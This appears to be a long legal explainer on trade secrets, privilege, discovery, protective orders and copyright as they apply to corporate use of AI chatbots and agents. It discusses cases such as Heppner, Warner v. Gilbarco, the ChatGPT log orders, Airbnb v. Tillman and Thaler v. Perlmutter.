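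Some law firms think the outcome depends on the tool's terms and the company's own controls. Ropes & Gray argued in July 2026 that the consequence of disclosure depends on how the platform received the information and what it was allowed to do with it. Foley Hoag's *Litigating Trade Secret Claims Focused on Generative AI* describes the danger in *Trinidad* as not universal, because many business versions of AI tools include confidentiality terms and large customers can sometimes negotiate their own.

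The two camps disagree less than their headlines suggest. IPWatchdog compares a business licence to a confidentiality agreement with a consultant, which courts have long accepted as a reasonable measure. But it considers a licence alone unlikely to be enough, and expects judges to examine who had access, what the internal policy allowed and whether staff received training. Both camps would expect a trade secret to stay protected on a well-run business account, and both doubt that a customer list would stay protected if someone pasted it into a free chatbot with the list owner's approval. They are more likely to disagree when a consumer account has model training switched off, when a company buys business accounts but never tells staff what they may enter, or when an employee breaks the rules.

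The contextual view fits *Monsanto* better. The Supreme Court reached opposite results for the same kind of data, sent to the same agency, depending on what the agency had promised. A court that ignored the AI tool's terms would be relying on one sentence of that judgment while disregarding its outcome.

The standard for reasonable protection is likely to become more demanding. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics* (2026), the trade secrets lawyer Sarah Tishler says the internet raised the bar for protecting trade secrets, despite fears in the 1990s that it would destroy them, and she expects AI to raise it again. Another lawyer, James Pooley, says hacking led courts to expect better cybersecurity. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke's *Is Your AI Tool Quietly Destroying Your Trade Secrets?* (2026), courts increasingly look for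 measures specific to AI tools. A general confidentiality policy that was adequate when Samsung's engineers first tried ChatGPT may therefore be inadequate now.

Lawyers still regard the case law as unsettled. Collings (2026) sees a growing body of law against putting proprietary information into public tools, but still calls it unstable in the title, *AI Practices To Protect Trade Secrets Amid Unstable Case Law*. WilmerHale's overview of August's trade secret rulings, in its monthly bulletin *Readily Ascertainable* (2026), mentions no decision about secrets in AI tools, and neither does its overview for September.

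### When one employee breaks the rules

If the insurer has bought business accounts and forbidden personal ones, and the engineer uses her own account anyway, it would be odd for her breach to end the insurer's trade secret protection. The Defend Trade Secrets Act treats disclosure by someone who owed a duty of secrecy as misappropriation, and it counts inducing a breach of that duty as an improper means of getting a secret. If every insider's breach ended protection, the owner would lose its claim against both the insider and any rival who induced the breach.

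The reasonable-measures test supports the same conclusion because it concerns the conduct of the trade secret's owner, which is the company. Reasonable measures sometimes fail. Greenberg Traurig's *Trade Secrets Year in Review 2025* describes a Fourth Circuit ruling that confidentiality agreements with employees were enough, at the pleading stage, to suggest reasonable measures. A company will need more evidence at trial.

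The employer's position weakens if it could have predicted the breach but did nothing to prevent it. A company that knows half a department uses personal chatbots, and offers no approved alternative, will struggle to argue that its written ban counts as a protective measure. IPWatchdog adds that an employee who accepts consumer terms can unknowingly commit the organisation to letting its data be used for training. That describes the practical effect well, but the employee's power to consent legally for the organisation is more doubtful, since employees usually have no authority to give away their employer's secrets.

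The employer's response after the paste also matters. Under the US statute, a recipient misappropriates a trade secret if it uses the secret without consent and knows, or has reason to know, that the secret came through someone who owed the owner a duty of secrecy. An insurer gives the provider that knowledge if it immediately writes to the provider, identifies the conversation and asks for its deletion. Any later training on the module would be hard to defend, although the provider could rely on the terms the engineer accepted. None of the cases above tested this argument, but the letter is still worth sending because it is evidence that the insurer treated the module as secret.

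If a rival learns the discounts from the provider's model, the employer is in a worse position. Once other insurers generally know the discounts, the employer loses the trade secret no matter how careful it was earlier, and it may have only its claim against the engineer.

### A dismissal in Beijing

A Beijing case that Chinese media reported in November 2026 involved another insurer with much weaker rules. Because it was an employment dispute, the court did not decide whether a trade secret had survived. Wang (2026), in *Dismissed for Uploading a Data Table to an AI Platform* (title translated from Chinese), reports that a Ms Wu did compliance checks in the insurer's legal department and had signed several confidentiality agreements. In July 2024 she uploaded a table of problems found in internal audits to an outside AI platform to help her analyse the data and make slides. A month later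 the company dismissed her for a serious breach of its information security rules and withheld her bonuses.

An arbitration panel ordered the insurer to take Wu back. Both sides then went to the Chaoyang District court, which also ruled for her. The rules the insurer relied on applied only to deliberate leaks, and the court found that Wu had meant to work faster. She had prepared the table herself, and her managers had recommended AI tools. The insurer had confidentiality rules but had not expressly banned outside AI tools or trained staff to use them. It could not prove that the table was confidential or that the upload had caused any loss. The court ordered the insurer to reinstate Wu and pay her about 46,000 yuan, and the insurer lost its appeal.

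The judge, Chai Xu, advised companies to classify their documents by secrecy and tell staff clearly what they must never upload. The same evidence would matter in an American trade secret case. An insurer suing a competitor would have trouble proving it took reasonable measures to protect its secrets if it could not show which tables were confidential and its managers had recommended outside tools without guidance. Chinese trade secret law also requires owners to take confidentiality measures.

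### Other people's secrets

Some of what staff paste into AI tools belongs to customers, suppliers or partners. Suppose the insurer's old module contains a table of repair costs that a data vendor supplied under a confidentiality agreement. If the agreement did not allow the insurer to send the table to an AI provider, the vendor can sue for breach of contract even if the table was never a trade secret.

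Whether entering another party's secret into an AI tool breaches a confidentiality agreement depends on the agreement's wording. Such agreements commonly permit disclosure to employees and advisers who need the information and have accepted similar duties, so a provider whose consumer terms include no duty of secrecy will almost never qualify. A provider bound by business terms may qualify if the agreement also covers subcontractors. Two other clauses often cause trouble. One limits the purpose for which the company may use the information, and training a model on it would usually fall outside that purpose. The other requires the company to return or destroy everything when the work ends, which it cannot promise if Anthropic keeps a flagged prompt for two years. Agreements signed before companies used these tools rarely mention AI, so the answer depends on their general clauses.

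The vendor may also have a trade secret claim. In the United States, a company that received a secret under a duty of confidentiality commits misappropriation if it discloses the secret without consent. The European Union's directive likewise makes disclosure unlawful when it breaches a confidentiality agreement.

The vendor's right in its table probably survives even after the module is pasted, because the vendor released the table only under a written duty of secrecy, which is a standard reasonable measure. But the insurer may lose its own right in the 400 lines and be sued over the table inside them. Damages could be small if nobody used the table, but the vendor might still end the contract, seek an injunction or invoke an indemnity.

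### Prompts and outputs as trade secrets

A prompt can be a trade secret. A company may spend months working out instructions that make a model assess insurance claims reliably, and a rival could save that effort by copying them. Ropes & Gray expects the best candidates to be structured prompt libraries and system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model before any user types anything. A single question that an employee improvised is a poor candidate because keeping it secret seldom gives it value.

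The owner has to say exactly what the secret is. Trinidad's "protocols and frameworks" were vague. Foley Hoag reports that in March 2026 a California court refused xAI an injunction against a law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. xAI had argued in generalities and had not identified any dataset or method distinct from its competitors'. A claims department would do better to point to a particular library and the tests that produced it than to "our prompting know-how". Not every part of a trade secret has to be secret. WilmerHale reports that in September 2026 another California court allowed a cybersecurity company's claim over a system that collected and analysed data from public and commercial sources.

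A system prompt is harder to keep secret when the product is public, because users can sometimes get the model to reveal it. *OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical*, filed in Massachusetts in February 2025, raised the question of whether extracting a prompt this way is misappropriation. A defendant can argue that it is reverse engineering, which the US statute permits, while the owner can argue that tricking the model is closer to misrepresentation, which the statute forbids. Ropes & Gray considers the question open. Companies can avoid this dispute by keeping valuable methods out of any prompt that a customer-facing model could reveal.

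AI outputs can also qualify as trade secrets, because trade secret law does not require a human author. This matters for software that copyright may not protect. But if a rival can get much the same result by making an ordinary request to the same model, the information is readily ascertainable and loses protection. In the Bloomberg article, the litigator Avery Williams contrasts somebody "coding in his basement using Claude" with a research team using its own customised model. The team's output is much more likely to qualify.

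AI could also weaken trade secret protection for information that nobody has entered into an AI tool. John Marsh, another lawyer quoted in the article, thinks customer lists are "on borrowed time" as trade secrets because a model may be able to assemble them from public sources.

### The insurer's module on two kinds of account

If the engineer used a company account under business terms, the insurer has a good case that the module is still secret. The provider promised confidentiality and agreed not to train on the text, so the *Monsanto* rule on recipients without a duty of secrecy does not apply. The insurer would still have to show that it took its own measures, such as a policy that allowed source code in that tool and limits on which staff could open the module. An opponent would look for gaps in the contract, and IPWatchdog expects one argument to be that providers keep some material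 for abuse monitoring even under zero data retention. That argument seems weak, since the provider still has a duty to keep the limited copy secret. The opponent would have a stronger argument if an engineer had pressed the feedback button or an administrator had switched on training.

If the secret was pasted into a personal account, the strict reading favours the opponent, because the provider made no promise of confidentiality, its terms may have allowed training, and the copy may last for years. The insurer's best reply is that it never agreed to the disclosure, which is credible if it had banned such accounts, provided an approved tool, enforced the ban and written to the provider as soon as it learned of the paste. Without those steps, it would have left the secret's protection to each employee's discretion. It would then probably lose in the United States and have the same difficulty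 showing "reasonable steps" in Europe.

The insurer's licences to its brokers also need to forbid disclosure and reverse engineering, whatever the engineer did. If a court found those licences lax, it could hold that they ended the trade secret's protection.

A company does not automatically get an injunction, even if its information is still a trade secret. WilmerHale reports that in September 2026 the Sixth Circuit overturned an order barring a former executive of an electrical contractor and his new employer from working for one of the contractor's customers. The contractor had accused him of passing on its pricing information, but the court found the contractor's prediction of future harm speculative. The court also threw out a forensic search of all his relevant devices and cloud accounts because the order did not define what the examiner should look for. An insurer that wants to inspect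 a former engineer's personal AI account should therefore identify the account, the dates and the code it expects to find.

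## Can courts and opponents obtain a company's prompts?

An insurer that asks a court to search a former engineer's AI account should expect a similar request in return. In a US civil lawsuit, each side can demand documents from the other if they are relevant to the case and the effort is proportionate to what is at stake. This process, called discovery, covers prompts and outputs just as it covers emails. If the owner of a software library sues the insurer for copying it into the new pricing module, the engineer's prompts are obvious evidence, and the insurer can't refuse to hand them over merely because they are confidential. Courts in continental Europe order much less disclosure, and an opponent there usually has to identify the specific documents it wants.

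A party must produce text it controls even if that text sits on a provider's servers, and a company controls staff chats that its administrators can export. The film studios Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are suing the image company Midjourney for copyright infringement. In June 2026 a California magistrate judge ordered the studios to hand over certain information about their own use of AI but refused Midjourney's broader requests, as Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use* reports.

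Attorney-client privilege and work product protection let a party withhold documents. The privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer to get or give legal advice, and a client usually loses it by sharing the communication with an outsider. Work product protection covers material that someone prepares because of a lawsuit, such as notes on a witness. It generally still applies after the material is shared with an outsider, unless the material is likely to reach the opponent. A court can also issue a protective order, which restricts how the parties use the documents they exchange, for example by allowing only lawyers and experts to read a company's pricing code.

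Neither privilege nor work-product protection would cover the engineer's prompts, because she was doing ordinary programming. The contested cases involve people who used AI to think through a legal problem.

### *United States v. Heppner*

Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, was charged with defrauding a company's investors of more than $150 million. In 2025, after he received a grand jury subpoena and knew he was the target, he used Claude to write reports on how he might defend himself. FBI agents who searched his home seized about 31 documents recording these chats. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal trial court in Manhattan ruled that prosecutors could read them. He knew of no earlier decision on the question.

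Privilege requires a communication between a client and a lawyer, and Rakoff considered the fact that Claude is not a lawyer enough to defeat the claim. Some commentators had compared a prompt to text typed into an online word processor, which is not a communication with anybody. He answered that typing into a word processor is not privileged either, and that every recognised privilege depends on "a trusting human relationship", such as one with a licensed professional.

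He also held that Heppner had no reasonable expectation that the chats were confidential. Under Claude's privacy policy, Anthropic collected prompts and outputs, trained on them, and could pass them to third parties, including regulators, even without a subpoena. Because Heppner had first shared the chats with Anthropic, they were also unlike notes a client makes before meeting a lawyer.

Rakoff found the purpose of the chats a closer question. The defence lawyers said Heppner had used Claude for the purpose of talking to them, but conceded that they hadn't told him to use it. Rakoff therefore asked whether Heppner was seeking legal advice from Claude itself, which tells users it can't give any. Heppner later sent the reports to his lawyers, but an unprivileged document does not become privileged when a lawyer receives it.

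The claim of work product protection failed for a related reason. In Rakoff's view, the doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking. Heppner's lawyers admitted that his reports had affected their strategy but had not reflected it when he wrote them. Rakoff openly disagreed with a 2021 decision from his own court that had protected material a party prepared without a lawyer's direction. In *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026), the law firm McGuireWoods found this part of the ruling surprising.

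The greatest risk to companies comes from a footnote in Rakoff's opinion. The defence had suggested in passing that the chats were privileged because Heppner had typed in things his lawyers told him. Rakoff replied that typing them in had waived the privilege, just as telling any other outsider would have. On that reasoning, a manager who pastes the general counsel's memo into a personal chatbot account may lose the privilege in the advice itself.

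### *Warner v. Gilbarco*

On 10 February 2026, the day Rakoff announced his decision in court, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti in Michigan reached the opposite result on work product in *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026). Sohyon Warner was suing her former employer, Gilbarco, without a lawyer and had used ChatGPT to prepare her case. Gilbarco asked for everything concerning her use of AI tools in the lawsuit, and Patti denied the request.

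Patti held that a party may withhold material it prepares for litigation, whether or not it has a lawyer. Gilbarco argued that Warner had waived this protection by using ChatGPT. Patti replied that a party waives work-product protection only by disclosing the material to an adversary or in a way that makes it likely to reach one. Patti added that AI programs "are tools, not persons", even if they have administrators in the background.

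The order has some weaknesses as a precedent. Gilbarco filed its motion after the discovery deadline, so Patti could have denied it on that ground alone, and his brief remarks on AI are an alternative ground. Above the Law's *The Heppner and Warner Rulings* (2026) faults him for ignoring that the tool may have kept Warner's text and trained on it. That objection matters more to privilege than to work product, because training on a text may compromise its secrecy but is unlikely to give Gilbarco access to Warner's notes.

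In March, Colorado Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell explained how the two decisions can be reconciled. In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.* (2026), another employment case brought by a man without a lawyer, she agreed with Patti. She pointed out that *Heppner* was a criminal case, whereas the federal rules for civil cases expressly protect material prepared by either a party or its lawyer. Heppner had also acted apart from his lawyers, while a person without a lawyer is both client and advocate. She added that if using an outside company's system ended all privacy, everyone with a Gmail account would have lost theirs.

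A company normally cannot appear in federal court without a lawyer, so it can't use the argument available to people who represent themselves. It can still rely on the wording of the civil rule. An insurer's claims manager who analyses a threatened lawsuit with an AI tool is preparing material for a party, so the insurer has a better argument for work-product protection in a civil case than Heppner had in a criminal one.

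### Does *Heppner* rely too much on the provider's terms?

Even people who agree with the outcome have criticized Rakoff's ruling on confidentiality. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, argue that he should have stopped once he found that Claude was not a lawyer. By relying on Anthropic's privacy policy, they say, he made a client's confidentiality depend on terms that few users read and none negotiate.

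Curl and Kshirsagar mainly compare using an AI tool to storing files in the cloud. Law firms keep privileged files on other companies' servers, under terms much like Anthropic's, without losing the privilege. In 2024 the Second Circuit, the appeals court whose rulings bind Rakoff, held that Google's terms did not end a user's reasonable expectation of privacy from the government in his email. Curl and Kshirsagar also give the example of a defendant who might lose the privilege by using an AI translator to write to her lawyer, while a richer defendant who hired an interpreter would keep it. They want courts to ask whether the client prepared the material for counsel, whether it reveals privileged communications, and whether the client took reasonable steps to keep it confidential.

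The comparison with an ordinary storage company is weakest when the AI provider trains on what it receives, because a storage company does not do that. Curl and Kshirsagar acknowledge the difference but consider it an open question whether training amounts to disclosure. Rakoff had other sufficient grounds, so a later judge can agree that Heppner's chats were not privileged without adopting Rakoff's view of the privacy policy.

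### Business accounts and work that a lawyer directs

The reasoning that the critics dislike helps companies that buy business accounts. If confidentiality depends on the provider's terms, terms that forbid training on inputs and promise secrecy should preserve it. This would protect a lawyer's memo that an employee pastes into the company's assistant, but it would not make the employee's own legal questions privileged, because the assistant is not a lawyer.

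Rakoff left open whether privilege would apply if a lawyer told the client to use the tool. He wrote that Claude "might arguably" then have functioned like a professional who acts as the lawyer's agent. He was referring to *United States v. Kovel*, a 1961 decision that extended privilege to a client's talks with an accountant whom the lawyer employed. The accountant worked much like an interpreter, helping the lawyer understand the client's affairs. A company could compare an AI assistant that summarises 10,000 emails for its lawyers to that accountant, but the comparison would be harder to make for an assistant that a manager consults about whether to settle.

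Neither *Heppner* nor *Warner* involved a represented party using a business account on a lawyer's instructions, and National Law Review called that situation unresolved after the two decisions. The company's position looks strongest when the lawyer gives the instruction before the work starts and there is a record of it. In a helpful parallel, Patti let Gilbarco withhold two internal investigation reports, one by its compliance counsel and one by a compliance investigator, because the company had prepared them in anticipation of litigation.

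The lawyer's own prompts have stronger protection. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a California copyright case, the authors' lawyers had tested ChatGPT by asking about the authors' books. A federal judge held in August 2024 that these prompts were opinion work product, the most strongly protected kind, because they revealed how the lawyers thought. The lawyers still had to produce the prompts behind the examples they used in the complaint.

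Experts who testify have much less protection. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) describes a November ruling in an environmental suit against Shell over a fuel terminal in Connecticut. The plaintiff's expert, the Harvard historian Naomi Oreskes, and her research assistant had used an OpenAI model to filter the documents she would read. District Judge Vernon Oliver held that the prompts were part of the basis for her opinions, so the plaintiff had to disclose them. The team's use of a dedicated Microsoft cloud environment did not shield the prompts.

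In the EU, privilege can also depend on which lawyer gives the instruction. The Court of Justice held in *Akzo Nobel* (2010) that communications with in-house lawyers are not privileged in the European Commission's competition investigations. In such an investigation, a company could not rely on instructions from its own legal department to protect an AI chat.

### The ChatGPT logs in the New York copyright cases

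A company's prompts can also become evidence in somebody else's lawsuit. News publishers and authors are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement in New York, and the publishers wanted users' conversations to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. They argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall were especially likely to delete their chats. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order in June.

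According to OpenAI, the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and API customers without zero data retention. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, the Edu version for universities, or API requests under zero data retention. Small firms that paid for the Team plan, since renamed Business, had a contract that ruled out training by default, but OpenAI still had to keep the chats they deleted. API customers without zero data retention could no longer count on deletion after 30 days.

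Customers had little chance to object. One company tried to intervene, but Wang denied its request because it had no lawyer. She also turned down an individual user who asked whether the order amounted to mass surveillance.

The preservation duty lasted until 26 September 2025, under an agreement between the parties that Wang approved in October. OpenAI then resumed its normal deletion, but it had to keep the logs it had already set aside and continue preserving logs from certain accounts that the publishers had identified.

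The parties also fought over how many conversations OpenAI had to hand over. The publishers first wanted 120 million, then accepted OpenAI's proposal of a random sample of 20 million consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI later offered to search the sample and produce only the relevant conversations, because it estimated that 99.99% were irrelevant to the case. In November 2025 Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample after removing identifying details. She reasoned that even chats without any copied articles were relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence.

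Stein affirmed that order on 5 January 2026, so the publishers won the dispute in the trial court. Rakoff relied on this ruling in *Heppner* to support the view that users have no substantial privacy interest in conversations they "voluntarily disclosed" to a platform that retains them in the normal course of business.

The sample contained no chats from Enterprise, Edu, Business or API customers, so the remaining risk to companies came from staff with personal accounts. If the insurer's engineer had pasted the module into one in 2024, the publishers' lawyers and experts could in principle have received it, including the discounts. This was unlikely, because OpenAI held tens of billions of conversations, and a protective order limited who could read the sample. But the insurer would have had no say in whether the module was disclosed, and probably would never have found out.

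### Using AI on an opponent's documents

A company in litigation also receives confidential documents from the other side, and its staff may want to use an AI tool to read them. Judges have responded by adding AI clauses to protective orders. In July 2025 a Minnesota court banned uploading confidential data to any generative AI platform, whether a free chatbot or a secure business system. Law360's *4 Emerging Approaches to AI Protective Order Language* calls this the bluntest approach.

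Dominguez Braswell's clause in *Morgan* instead lets a party enter confidential information into an AI tool only if its contract forbids the provider to store or use inputs for training, or to disclose them to others except where the service requires it. Any subcontractor must accept equivalent duties. The provider must also delete the material on request, and the party must keep written proof of these terms. Dominguez Braswell recognised that this would exclude most free and cheap tools, and that business accounts meeting the conditions might be too expensive for someone like Morgan.

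Even a business account may fail the deletion condition. Many customers can delete their chats, but a provider that keeps flagged prompts for two years may not be able to remove them on request. A company should check this before uploading anything, because the other side can ask which tool it used. Dominguez Braswell ordered Morgan to name every AI platform he had used on confidential documents, because he had not shown how the name alone would reveal his strategy. She also observed that the earlier protective order arguably already covered AI, although it did not mention it. Companies with older orders should not assume they can use AI just because the order doesn't mention it.

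*Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals*, decided in Kansas five days before *Morgan*, went further. Residents near a chemical plant were suing over its emissions, and the first protective order limited the use of AI tools only for confidential information. Magistrate Judge Angel Mitchell extended the limits to every document the parties exchange, including those not marked confidential. *Can 'Non-Confidential' Discovery Materials be Uploaded?* (Berman and Copeland, 2026) reports her concern that an open tool may keep the data, train on it and make it impossible to get back. This is a particular problem in discovery because parties often produce privileged documents by mistake and then demand their return.

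Mitchell still allowed closed tools with adequate safeguards. Mealey's *Judge Amends Protective Order On Use Of AI Tools* (2026) reports that a party must give written notice before using one, and that she was also concerned about US privacy laws and the GDPR. The plaintiffs objected that losing open tools would raise their costs, but she rejected the argument, according to eDiscovery Today's *Access to Open AI Tools for Reviewing Discovery Materials Denied by Court* (2026). The restriction favours the party that already pays for secure software, usually the company in a suit like this.

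AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, make it less obvious when someone has shared a document. In *Airbnb v. Tillman*, a trademark case, the protective order covered the use of AI tools. Before submitting confidential information to one, a party had to certify in writing that it could delete the information from the tool, that unauthorised people had no access, and that the environment was secure. Alan Tillman, who was defending himself, kept Airbnb's files in a folder on his own computer and gave Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, access to that folder. He did not certify anything, and he told Airbnb's lawyers that nothing had been uploaded.

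On 2 December 2026 Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland ruled that Tillman had submitted Airbnb's confidential files to an AI agent by giving it access to the folder. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) reports that Tillman conceded the program had reviewed a confidential expert report. Wieland barred him from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material and ordered him to move the files out of his tools' reach and pay Airbnb's reasonable expenses for the sanctions motion. She refused to ban AI from the whole case or strike the filings he had written with its help.

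Her interpretation fits the way these tools work. An agent that runs on a laptop still sends what it reads to the provider's model, so a file can leave the computer without anyone uploading it. A folder that an agent could open but never did would be a harder case. Tillman's case did not raise that question, because his agent had read at least one document, and he would have lost even under the narrower definition of "submission" he proposed.

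Tillman's account was at least at the Business level, but that did not protect him. He told Airbnb that he could erase his own folder but could not certify what happened in OpenAI's retention and backup systems. Most companies are in the same position and would have to rely on the provider's contractual promise. Wieland's ruling may still change, because Tillman can file objections with the district judge.

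### Storing little and keeping evidence

These orders give a company good reasons to have its provider store as little as possible, because a provider cannot hand over text it does not have. OpenAI, for example, could not preserve API prompts it never kept. But in the United States, a company must stop deleting relevant records once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. If it loses electronic records through carelessness and cannot replace them, the court may order measures to repair the harm. If it meant to deprive the other side of them, the court may tell the jury to assume that the records were unfavourable to the company.

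Zero data retention does not by itself breach this duty, since a company may delete routine records before it can foresee a dispute. But once the library's owner writes to the insurer alleging copying, the engineer's prompts for the module become relevant. If she keeps working on it under zero retention, the provider will discard those prompts, so the insurer has to save its own copies. Her coding assistant may already keep transcripts on her computer, in which case the insurer must stop it from deleting them.

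Shell's opponents had told Shell that Oreskes's team stored no experimental prompts. Oliver then gave the opponents until 18 December 2026 to disclose the prompts the team had used, though Minerva26 notes that no complete record exists. The parties' August 2024 agreement on handling expert materials did not mention AI.

Federal prosecutors now have instructions to ask about the same gap. On 3 December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on how to judge the compliance programmes of companies that develop, deploy or use "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's official term for AI. A prosecutor's opinion of a company's programme can affect whether it faces charges and how severe any settlement is.

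In the memorandum, Attorney General Todd Blanche tells prosecutors to examine whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people instructed, decided and did around an AI system, and of what the system did. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) reports that Blanche gives zero data retention as an example of a choice to examine. Prosecutors are to ask whether that choice was reasonable given the risks of the use, and whether the company kept other evidence. They may also ask whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems, and whether the company could preserve evidence once an investigation began.

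The memorandum does not forbid zero data retention. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, reports that Blanche disclaims any new legal obligation or required "recordkeeping procedure". The department's earlier compliance guidance already covered policies on keeping communications data, according to Jenner & Block's *Key Insights from Updated DOJ Guidance*. But companies may now need to justify in writing a privacy setting that many lawyers recommend. This is easy for a tool that polishes marketing copy, but much harder for an agent that approves insurance claims overnight if nobody can later find out why it refused one.

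The EU's GDPR, however, does not let a company keep personal data longer than its purpose requires, so an insurer with European customers cannot store every prompt forever in case an American prosecutor asks for them. Robinson notes that it is not yet clear how prosecutors will treat retention choices made to comply with privacy law.

A company can reduce the conflict by having the provider store nothing and keeping its own log, which it deletes after a fixed period unless a dispute begins. The log need not contain every word. For an agent that handles claims, the instructions, approvals and actions may be enough to explain a decision. This keeps the record out of lawsuits against the provider, but the company's own opponents can still demand it. In the library owner's suit, a log could show that the engineer wrote the disputed lines herself, or that she had asked the assistant to copy them.

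## Does anyone own the copyright in AI output?

US copyright requires human authorship, so a log that shows whether the engineer wrote the disputed lines may also be used to settle whether the insurer owns them. The insurer can still use and sell lines that nobody owns, but so can any competitor who lawfully gets a copy. That hardly matters for an internal memo but could matter a great deal for a logo, an illustrated handbook or a program.

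### *Thaler v. Perlmutter*

The leading American case concerns an image produced in 2012 by the Creativity Machine, an AI system built by the computer scientist Stephen Thaler. In May 2019 Thaler applied to register the image, which he had titled "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", with the US Copyright Office. He named the machine as the sole author and himself as the owner. The Office refused because no human had created the work. Thaler lost in the trial court in 2023, and the D.C. Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the refusal in March 2025.

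The Copyright Act of 1976 does not define "author". In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), Judge Millett, writing for the court, inferred the meaning from the rest of the statute. A copyright belongs to the author from the moment of creation, so the author must be able to own property. The copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and some rights pass to the author's widow, widower or children. A transfer of ownership requires the owner's signature, and joint authors must intend to merge their contributions. Machines have no heirs, signatures or intentions, and the Act treats them as tools wherever it mentions them.

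Millett relied on the provisions taken together and did not make any one of these features a condition of authorship. Nineteenth-century married women, for example, could be authors even though the law barred them from owning copyrights. Millett also relied on history. The Copyright Office had formally required a human author since 1973, and a commission that Congress set up in 1974 concluded that a computer, like a camera or a typewriter, was an "inert instrument". The court inferred that Congress shared this understanding when it passed the 1976 Act.

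The commission's comparison fits today's models badly. It assumed that a computer does only what a person directs it to do, which would make the user the author of everything that comes out, as a writer using a typewriter is. A language model determines nearly all the wording itself. This doesn't help Thaler, because a machine isn't an author however much it contributes, but it does make it harder for a user to claim the output as her own.

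Thaler also pointed out that companies can be authors although they are not human. Under the rule on works made for hire, the employer is "considered the author" of what employees create in their jobs. The D.C. Circuit relied on the word "considered" to conclude that the rule passes a human creator's rights to the employer, so there must first be a human creator. The insurer therefore owns the copyright in whatever its engineer writes at work. It cannot use the same rule to claim what her AI assistant writes by treating the software as an employee.

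Because Thaler claimed no human contribution, the judges did not need to decide how much is enough, and they set aside the existing disputes over that question. They noted that the rule does not prevent copyright in work that a person makes with the help of AI. Thaler later argued that he was the author because he had made and used the machine. But he had told the Copyright Office that the machine worked autonomously, and the trial court held that he had given up the argument. The appeals court did not consider it. The appeals court also did not decide whether the Constitution requires a human author, so Congress remains free, for now, to protect machine-made works.

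On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal, as Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Denies Review in AI Authorship Case* (2026) reports. The Court turns down the great majority of cases, and a refusal is not a ruling, so it neither approves the lower court's judgment nor binds any other court. Many people took it as a ruling anyway. *A recent entry into paradise*, a post by the copyright scholar Andrés Guadamuz on his blog TechnoLlama, cites a tweet with 10.5 million views that announced that AI art was now officially ineligible for copyright.

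The D.C. Circuit's ruling in *Thaler* binds only the federal trial court in Washington, but judges elsewhere will probably follow it on the same facts, because no appeals court has gone the other way. In related cases, the Seventh Circuit refused copyright in a wildflower garden whose form came from nature, and the Ninth Circuit held that a monkey could not sue for copyright infringement over a photograph it took of itself. A company that names a machine as the author should therefore expect to lose anywhere in the United States. *Thaler* did not decide when a person who uses AI counts as the author of the output.

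### What the Copyright Office accepts

The U.S. Copyright Office concluded in a January 2025 report that copyright protects AI output only where a human author "has determined sufficient expressive elements" (*Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report*, 2025). Writing a prompt alone does not meet that test. The Office's reason, quoted in Barry Sookman's *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI* (2025), is that prompts work as instructions that "convey unprotectible ideas".

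The US Copyright Office's standard example is a request for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare. The poem may follow the user's idea by mentioning copyright and sounding like Shakespeare, but the model determines its expression, including the rhymes, the words in each line and the structure.

The report limits this conclusion to "current generally available technology", a phrase that opens the account in IPWatchdog's *Part Two* (2025). The Office was describing tools as of early 2025 and left room to change its view if users gained finer control. Image models have since become much better at making one requested change without altering the rest of a picture.

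A person can own parts of an AI-assisted work in three other ways. If she gives the model her own work, such as a drawing, she keeps her copyright in whatever parts of it are still recognisable in the output. If she selects and arranges AI material creatively, she can own the arrangement. If she changes the material enough, she can own her changes. In each case copyright covers only the human contribution, so a competitor can copy the rest.

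Three registration decisions show how the Office applies these rules. Kristina Kashtanova wrote the text of the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* and made its pictures with the image generator Midjourney, using hundreds or thousands of prompts. The Office first registered the whole book. When it learned how Kashtanova had made the pictures, it replaced the registration in February 2023 with one that covers only the text and the arrangement of pictures and text on the page. A publisher that copied the whole book would infringe, but one that copied a single picture probably would not.

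Jason Allen's *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, another Midjourney picture, won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. The Office offered to consider registering Allen's own edits if he gave up his claim to the part Midjourney generated. He declined, the Office refused the whole application, and he sued.

The Copyright Office at first refused to register *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, but did so on 30 January 2025 after Kent Keirsey, who runs the image software company Invoke, showed it a recording of how he made the picture. He started from a generated picture, then marked one region after another and had the model fill each again, about 35 times in all, keeping the results he liked. The registration covers his selection, coordination and arrangement of the AI material, not any individual region, so the protection is strongest against someone who copies the whole picture.

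Anyone who registers a work with more than a trivial amount of AI material must disclaim that material. A brief statement is enough, and the Copyright Office does not ask which tool produced which part. A court can invalidate a registration whose owner knowingly left out this information, so a narrower registration that survives a lawsuit is worth much more than a broader one that may not. The Office still registers works with AI material, and its count of these registrations rose from hundreds in January 2025 to thousands a year later.

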